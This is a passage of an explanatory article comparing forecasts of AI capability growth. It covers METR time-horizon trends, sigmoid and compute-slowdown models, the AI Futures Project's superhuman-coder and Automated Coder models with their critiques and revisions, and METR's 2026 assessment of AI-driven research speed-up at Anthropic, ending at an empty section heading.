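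To predict the break in early 2024, a forecaster would have needed to know that reinforcement learning was about to work much better on language models, and to guess whether it would cause a jump, a steeper slope or both. They would also have needed to estimate the size of the effect, which was hard even after the cause was known. Kwa and colleagues' guess that such training would raise the growth rate has held up so far, but ryan_greenblatt greatly overestimated what it might bring by August 2025.

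A comment on *METR Time Horizons* also attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, but interprets it as temporary. On this reading, METR's 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly with reinforcement learning, then returned to its old slope once that training became expensive. The trend would then have changed in level but not in slope. METR's later figures don't fit this well, since the 80% horizon doubled about every three months between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, although METR changed its tasks in between.

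If reinforcement learning on checkable answers caused the break, as Epoch AI proposes, progress should have sped up less on tasks that software can't check and on tasks unlike those used in training. WeirdML V2 fits this prediction, but Epoch AI proposed the explanation after seeing that result. Epoch AI would like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics, which would be a fairer test if someone writes down the expected slopes before fitting the lines.

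## Forecasts that progress will slow

Exponential growth can't continue forever, so forecasters disagree only about when it will slow. Some see the start of a slowdown in METR's existing measurements. Others expect one because computing power and other inputs can't keep growing at their recent pace.

### A sigmoid through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons. The standard formula for such a curve is

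h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. The date t0 is the inflection point, when the horizon reaches half its ceiling and the gain in hours per month begins to shrink. METR had reported that sigmoids fitted to its data put this date far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed.

Three of METR's measurements on its original tasks show how that can happen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes in November. The releases were almost evenly spaced, but the horizon grew by 95% over the first gap and only 59% over the second. The sigmoid through all three points has a ceiling of 4.6 hours and an inflection point in September 2025.

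The forecast also depends on how the fit weighs errors. METR's straight line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid minimises squared errors in the horizon itself. A 10% miss on a model with a 173-minute horizon then counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, so the newest few models largely determine the curve.

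Their second model adds a structural prior. It treats capability as the product of base ability and reasoning, each of which improves at its own rate and then levels off. If each component doubles every 14 months, capability doubles every seven months at first, then every 14 months once one component levels off, and stops growing once both have.

Ge and colleagues prove a more general result for a product of k technologies that mature one after another:

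f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ is the standard sigmoid, x is time and α is the gap between technologies. Capability climbs through many orders of magnitude while some technologies are still immature, and once the last one passes its inflection point, capability stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. A plateau could therefore soon follow a long period of fast growth. But on a logarithmic scale, growth under this formula can only slow down, because its rate is in effect the number of technologies that have not yet levelled off. To reproduce a speed-up like that of 2024, the formula would need a technology that starts to contribute only once someone invents it.

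The two-component model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, after which the two-component model levels off while METR's forecast keeps climbing. Ge and colleagues say they want to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they call a plateau a highly plausible alternative. They acknowledge that they tested their models only on the data used to fit them, that these models have more parameters than METR's line, and that nobody has yet validated the assumption that the components multiply.

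### Why an early sigmoid looks like an exponential

The formula for the sigmoid can also be written as

1/h = 1/L + 1/g

where g is the exponential that the curve follows at the start. While g is far below the ceiling, 1/L is negligible and the data contain almost no information about L. The table follows an exponential that doubles every four months and two sigmoids that begin along it.

| Month | Exponential | Ceiling of 64 hours | Ceiling of 8 hours |
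|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| 0 | 60 minutes | 59 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 12 | 8 hours | 7.1 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 57 hours | 7.9 hours |

At month 0, the two curves differ by only about 10%, although their ceilings differ by a factor of eight. METR put its error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. A sigmoid falls to half the exponential exactly at its inflection point, so a single measurement with that much error can't reveal the bend any earlier. Measuring several models narrows the error, but less than independent measurements would, because METR tests them all on the same tasks.

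The three-point calculation is just as fragile. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 200 minutes instead of 173, the ceiling would be almost 15 hours instead of 4.6. A score above 212 minutes would remove the ceiling, because growth would no longer be slowing. METR's interval for that model runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

### What later models did to the curve

Ge and colleagues' data do not include Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By December 2025, as The Decoder reported, METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is above the 4.6-hour ceiling in the three-point calculation. If Opus 4.5 replaces GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the third point, no sigmoid fits, because the horizon grew faster in the second interval than in the first.

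Later results were further from the forecasts. METR's trend, with time horizons doubling every seven months, reaches only about five hours by July 2026, when the two forecasts were due to diverge, but Claude Opus 4.6 was already measured at 12 hours that February. The exponential forecast was too low, and a plateau starting in July would have been even lower.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but denies that this tends to happen just when someone is analysing it. One example is solar power, where official forecasters kept wrongly predicting that yearly growth was about to level off. Another is the airspeed record, which climbed through three or four generations of engine as each type reached its limit and was replaced by a better one. The climb stopped when ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h and nobody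 had enough reason to pay for a successor. New methods can therefore keep a trend going long after the old ones are exhausted, but only while people keep finding and funding them.

The essay proposes using Lindy's law to forecast a trend that nobody understands. Under this law, the median wait until the trend changes shape equals the time since it last did. Counting from 2019, the median wait is seven years, and the chance of a change within two years is 22%. But METR's trend changed slope in 2024. Counting from then, the median wait is two and a half years, and the chance of a change within two years is 44%. That change could speed progress up or slow it down.

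*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also provides some evidence about base ability. It measures the length of task the model can do without first writing out its reasoning, which is probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier study by the same group, with data up to April 2026, had forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra came close to the top of the test, and training in reasoning may also improve answers given without it. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that base ability has levelled off.

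### If compute grows more slowly

A forecaster can expect progress to slow even if past data show no slowdown. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that time horizons and OpenAI's research and development compute had both grown at steady rates up to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute.

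Ideas may get harder to find, so algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. After a short adjustment, efficiency grows at r times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of the total, then

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ε, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same, is 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. They take a value of about 0.95 for r from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, the horizon's logarithmic growth rate is 0.89 times that of compute, which is close to OpenAI's record, where the two rates were nearly equal.

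The forecast does not depend on either estimate. It multiplies past horizon growth by the ratio of future to past compute growth, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on press reports of OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028. The forecast is that models will reach month-long tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, with a seven-year delay at 80% success.

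The delay is longer at 80% because more of the growth is still to come when the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one five doublings away arrives 35 months late.

To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms hardly vary with size. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each set of results. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and adjusting the forecast for this increases the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. But they inferred most of these horizons from benchmark scores, and two families are too few to establish how returns change with scale.

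Besides OpenAI's plans, longer lead times are a reason to expect slower compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. That rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035. Average growth over the decade would then be about 1.5-fold a year, roughly half the old rate in logarithmic terms, before accounting for cheaper chips.

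### Can better algorithms make up the difference?

Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. An appendix adds human researchers to the model, whose number at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

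The same appendix implies that if compute growth fell from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the effective amount of research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to cancel the slowdown. No company can hire that fast, so AI systems would have to supply most of the increase. The main disagreement about this forecast is over whether they can.

One recent case suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. This makes a fixed ratio between training compute and capability harder to defend, but it doesn't refute the forecasting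 model outright, because that model also counts compute used for experiments.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review and that it isn't confident in this conclusion. METR also warned that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

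### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Some forecasters expect a slowdown earlier than Whitfill and colleagues do, because they think reinforcement learning gave a one-off gain after 2024. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forum post, suggests that the gain came while reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the gain stopped soon, it would permanently bring the old trend forward by less than a year.

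Further growth gets expensive once the two stages use similar amounts of compute. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase is almost free, while the third multiplies the cost of training by 5.5.

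In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that increasing the computation used for reinforcement learning also improves models relatively little. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. Giving the model 100 times more computation while it answered raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Because this gain is about half as large, an improvement that takes 100 times as much computation at answering time would take about 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

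In early 2026, in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected a bit of slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that with the compute companies already had. He also noted that METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies spend more on each attempt, a cost the chart doesn't show.

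Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also attributes much of the gain to longer reasoning but argues that the resulting cost is less persistent. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens (the units of text a model produces) to score about 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach a similar score. The cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in those eight months, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that decline may be specific to benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

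Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and a better training algorithm can change the slope of the curves. In one much smaller-scale study, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a common one. If that difference carried over to the largest models, Ord's factor of 10,000 would become 100.

So far, the one-off gain has lasted longer than the forum comment expected. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week in September 2026 was about a year and a half ahead of the old seven-month doubling trend. Reinforcement learning may still be growing from its small base, or something else may have taken over, as reasoning models did when Epoch AI found progress speeding up. The same forum thread quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of a breakthrough that would soon lead to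 superhuman coders at perhaps 8% a year, which implies a 34% chance of at least one in five years.

### When the forecasts part

The table starts from 40 hours in early September 2026 and compares continued fast growth with two kinds of slowdown. The ceiling of 200 hours is only an example.

| Path | June 2027 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 860 hours | 8,600 hours |
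| Doubling every 7 months from January 2027 | 150 hours | 280 hours | 910 hours |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 200 hours | 125 hours | 170 hours | 196 hours |

For June 2027, the forecasts from continued growth and from a return to the seven-month trend differ by less than a factor of two, which one METR measurement could easily miss. By December they differ by a factor of three. Distinguishing the seven-month trend from the sigmoid would take until 2028. These comparisons require METR to have enough tasks that take people several months. A fair test of Ord's view also requires data on the cost of each attempt.

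The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't require such long tasks. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models would rise from 170 at the end of 2026 to 184 a year later at its current pace, but only to 176 at the older pace of 6 points a year. New record-setting models usually score within about 5 points of the line, so the end of 2027 is again the earliest reasonable date to judge whether progress has slowed.

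The timing of a slowdown would help identify its cause. If the horizon grows more slowly in 2027 while compute keeps growing at its usual rate, that would support Ord and the forum comment. Whitfill and colleagues predict little slowing until OpenAI's compute growth eases around 2028, so the main test of their forecast will be in 2029 or 2030. If compute growth has halved by then and the horizon is still doubling as fast as before, their proportional rule is wrong.

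## The AI Futures models and forecasts that progress will speed up

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, builds its forecasts around the possibility that AI systems will do the research that improves them, which forecasts of a slowdown mostly leave out. It starts from METR's time horizon trend and adds two structural priors that bend it upwards: that each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last, and that AI will speed up AI research.

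*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the timelines model published with the scenario. The model forecasts the date of the first superhuman coder, an AI system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. To qualify, the company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

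The simpler of the model's two methods starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The two forecasters chose most of the other inputs separately. All lengths are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year.

| Input (median) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| 80% range for that horizon | 1 month to 1,200 years | 16 hours to 2 years |
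| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that doublings get slower | 10% | 10% |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research from a superhuman coder | 8.5-fold | 5.5-fold |

Lifland thought a horizon of six months on real work would be enough. He multiplied it by 20, to ten years on METR's tasks, because those tasks are easier than real ones and METR timed people who are not the best in the field. The doubling time of 4.5 months is also a judgement, between METR's seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.

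Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes ten doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 45 months and ends in December 2028. Reaching Lifland's ten years takes 16.3 doublings and ends in 2031. The model then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems internally than they have released.

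### Why each doubling might take less time

Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a ten-year one. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* attributes this to a few general skills, such as planning, organisation and learning new skills during the project, which let people treat a big project as a series of small ones. An AI model with these skills could use them on projects of any length. AI models might therefore need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both steps are between 16 and 17 doublings of task length.

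The same post also gives a reason to doubt that progress will speed up. If models have to learn long tasks by practising them, each doubling could get harder instead of easier, because developers can't make a model practise founding companies billions of times.

The mathematics is a geometric series. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction d of the one before, then n doublings take

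T + Td + Td² + … + Td^(n−1)

Multiplying this sum by d and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except T − Td^n, so

time for n doublings = T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

When d is below one, d^n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Infinitely many doublings then take a total time of only T/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite after that time.

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling of four months.

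| Horizon reached | Doublings | Constant | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 3.4 | 14 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| 1 working year | 7.0 | 28 months | 24 months | 21 months |
| 10 working years | 10.3 | 41 months | 33 months | 26 months |
| 1,200 working years | 17.2 | 69 months | 47 months | 33 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 80 months | 40 months |

The three curves are almost the same for the first year, but later they differ by years. A low d also makes the required horizon matter less. Raising that horizon from one working year to 1,200 working years adds 41 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 13 months if d is 0.9.

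In simulations where doublings sped up, Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling take 0.9 times as long as the one before. With their first doubling of 4.5 months, Jurkovic's 1.5-month horizon arrives after 29 months, instead of the 45 it would take at a constant doubling time, and Lifland's ten-year horizon arrives after 37 months instead of 73.

### Adding AI's help with research

These waits assume that research continues at its 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of that year's progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, and assumed that AI assistance would speed up only the algorithmic half. If a superhuman coder makes algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast, overall progress becomes (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times as fast. This overall speedup is the AI-attributable acceleration. In the simulations, it rises gradually until the superhuman coder arrives, so it shortens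 the later stages most.

Lifland's median from this method was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, which requires more than a long horizon on METR's tasks. It starts from the date when AI models are expected to match the best humans on RE-Bench, then adds time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and real work. The table gives median estimates for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the estimates of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

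| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Most of these numbers are based on little data. For larger codebases, Lifland estimated that the extra code was equivalent to two doublings of task length, at three months each. He then halved the result because a model would find it easier to handle more code if nothing else about the task got harder. He set his range by multiplying and dividing that estimate by six.

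The second method gave medians of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After they allowed for factors outside the models, their overall medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033. In the AI 2027 scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of those overall medians. The scenario uses 2027 because it was among the most likely single years.

### titotal's critique and the reply

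In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and his colleagues later answered it point by point, conceding several errors but defending the superexponential curve, which was titotal's main target.

titotal showed that two different accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fit METR's past data almost equally well. One reaches infinity by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months at that date. The data therefore can't justify the first curve, and the argument about skills has to. titotal doubted that argument too, because language models learn from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

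Lifland and his colleagues agreed that the faster growth since 2024 was weak evidence for their curve. They relied instead on the argument about skills and on METR's point that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. After more thought, they said they should have given faster doublings a probability above 45%. But when Lifland estimated how much harder longer tasks get, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve, he found that the curve bends too early. He expected it to bend substantially only once horizons reach weeks or months. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was equally simple.

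titotal's second objection was that the starting point hardly matters. Suppose today's horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 36 doublings lower. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, the model would still reach Jurkovic's 1.5 months after 45 months, only 15 months later than before. With constant doublings the delay would be over 13 years.

The reply was that nobody should change the starting horizon by itself. If doublings get faster as horizons grow, they must have been much slower at 15 nanoseconds. Running the same formula backwards gives a doubling time of about 16 years there. This answers the objection algebraically, but it also means that the 4.5 months and the 0.9 only make sense together, at one particular horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic now warn in their forecast that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance of superexponential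 growth.

The third objection exposed a real mistake. When titotal ran the model backwards with Jurkovic's settings, the model put algorithmic research in 2022 at about 0.6 times its normal speed, which would mean AI tools had slowed it down. But Jurkovic thought AI tools had made it 3% to 30% faster in those years.

The cause was an error in how the code interpolated the speed-up between its starting value of 1.1 and its final value of 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above one, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway along, this gives a speed-up of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The code interpolated the whole speed-up instead, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. For progress that would take 60 months at the 2024 pace, the mistake shortens the forecast time from 39 months to 31. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that it made their median about nine months too early.

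With the error fixed, the superexponential version fitted past horizons much better and the exponential version fitted them worse. Lifland and his colleagues attributed the good fit partly to luck because they hadn't tested the model on past data before publishing it.

titotal also objected to the number of inputs set by hand. The original model used 0.9 for d with no range around it, although few inputs affect the date more. It also came with a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the program never used that curve, and each forecaster entered a date range directly. The best-known graph of the scenario's forecast wasn't an output of the model either. Lifland and his colleagues accepted that they should have explained the last two points better, and had already added a range for d. They defended the use of judgement, since any forecast of this kind needs it, and added a disclaimer that says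 so.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted the largest single correction. The original model left out the tendency of research to get harder as easy discoveries run out, and including it moved the median by 13 months. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The median moved by more than two years without any new data about AI, which shows how much it depended on how the model was built.

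### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. This milestone has a lower efficiency requirement than the superhuman coder.

METR's trend still sets the level of ability required. The model first converts the trend from calendar time to effective compute, then extends it until the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The result is the amount of effective compute required. To find the date, the model simulates how quickly effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows. A reader who discussed the model with its authors summarised the main relationships in a comment, and they can be simplified to

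research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

Research taste is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Experiment throughput depends on both coding labour and compute, so faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

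If β is one and AI permanently doubles research effort compared with what it would have been, software efficiency at first grows twice as fast. Once efficiency is twice what it would otherwise have been, the greater difficulty of finding improvements cancels out the extra effort, and growth returns to its old rate. In the April 2025 model, the same increase in effort would have doubled the growth rate permanently.

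With Lifland's median inputs and faster doublings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicts December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference of about five years to these changes.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone, including diminishing returns | about 2 years |
| Slower growth of compute and research staff | about 1 year |
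| Compute for experiments as a separate limit | about 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about the time horizon | about 1 year |

Only the last row contains much new evidence. In that row, 0.6 years comes from 80% horizons having grown more slowly than Lifland expected, but that evidence soon reversed. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.5 months from March 2025, it would have reached 51 minutes in November 2025, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes. The same rate gives 2 hours 10 minutes for May 2026, but METR estimated 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, although on revised tasks.

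### What drives the date

According to the reader's notes, the forecast date of an Automated Coder depends most on the current doubling time, how quickly doublings speed up, and the required horizon. Only the doubling time comes fairly directly from measurements.

Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, tested the second of these. With his settings, the model gives an Automated Coder in 2029. If he keeps the doubling time constant and changes nothing else, it gives 2034. If the constant doubling time is about four months, the faster rate seen in recent models, it gives 2030. A forecaster who expects the recent rate to continue therefore gets nearly the same date without superexponential growth.

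The authors disagreed about the horizon required. Kokotajlo chose three years and Lifland about 130. The reader thought either was far more than an AI would need to automate most coding, and Kokotajlo agreed about the longer one. At a constant four months per doubling, going from the shorter horizon to the longer would take 22 months. No experiment can settle the disagreement yet, because nobody has timed people on three-year tasks.

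Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted the model's results. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. His 80% range was 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. He thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, once reinforcement learning could no longer grow so fast.

After AI automates coding, the model simulates how quickly it automates research taste. In the model, the best human researchers get about 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher, and AI keeps improving beyond them. This leads to runaway progress only if better taste improves AI faster than ideas get harder to find. In Lifland's median case it doesn't, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In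 38% of his simulations, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

This part of the model has the least evidence behind it. Kokotajlo trusted it less than the part about coding and didn't expect much new evidence within a year.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had started with a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5 because of METR's revised tasks and the results of new models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

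That change probably accounts for most of Kokotajlo's shift. In the formula for faster doublings, every wait is proportional to T. The wait from January 2026 to late 2029 is 46 months, and cutting T from 5.5 months to 4 shortens it to about 33.

Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 was thus his reason both for expecting faster progress and for thinking less of it was needed, so the two changes are not independent, though both may be right.

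The authors were already looking to replace the required horizon. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two alternatives, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They most trust coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It measures the output of individual workers, so it differs from AI-attributable acceleration.

In its simplest form, this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of his estimates at a time.

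| Setting | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | May 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The two alternative values for current uplift come from an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, which gave an average of 4, and a METR study, which found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo thought Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their uplift. Using one source instead of the other moves the date by more than two and a half years.

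The growth rate is also hard to measure. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors adjust this to 3.5 months to correct for an unusually strong model at the end of that period. But the calculation is very sensitive to the first survey. If the true uplift at that time was 1.5, the uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two.

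The other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring and find the corresponding index score. They expect the relationship between revenue and the index to weaken, so their median estimate of current revenue growth is five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold.

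Kokotajlo found it striking that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him almost the same date. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

Overall, their forecasts were slightly earlier than in April. Halstead, forecasting for the first time, put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, below the model's 70%. The three also said that their dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Their earlier forecasts were inconsistent about this, so small changes between forecasts are hard to interpret.

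### How fast reality has followed AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also uses its scenario as a forecast. It compares the scenario's predictions with what has happened, estimates the pace of real events as a percentage of the scenario's, and stretches the remaining timeline to match. In April 2026 it put the pace at roughly 65%. In August the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

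Kokotajlo took 75% as his central figure, which would put the arrival of an Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after April 2025, since 20 months divided by 0.75 is about 27 months, and divided by 0.6 is about 33.

Part of the apparent acceleration since April may come from a change in grading. In August the authors dropped some older predictions, including the scenario's mid-2025 benchmark scores, and its score for SWE-bench Verified had been too high. But they also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping research when the scenario began, which made progress look further behind the scenario on that measure.

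The political predictions did worse than the technical ones. By mid-2026 in the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring compute a high priority. The authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was predicting that the public would consider AI more important, when a survey showed no rise. They did better in predicting that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. The gap was about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they suspected that the true gap was longer.

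Projecting from a single percentage also assumes that reality will keep the same pace relative to the scenario. Much of what the authors have graded so far would follow from extending existing trends. The scenario's later dates depend most on progress speeding up sharply once AI does most of the research, and events up to August 2026 hardly test that speedup.

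## New forecasts after the speed-up at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by more than a year.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

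A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. They did not test the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

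Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a notice at the top, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

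### Did the slope change?

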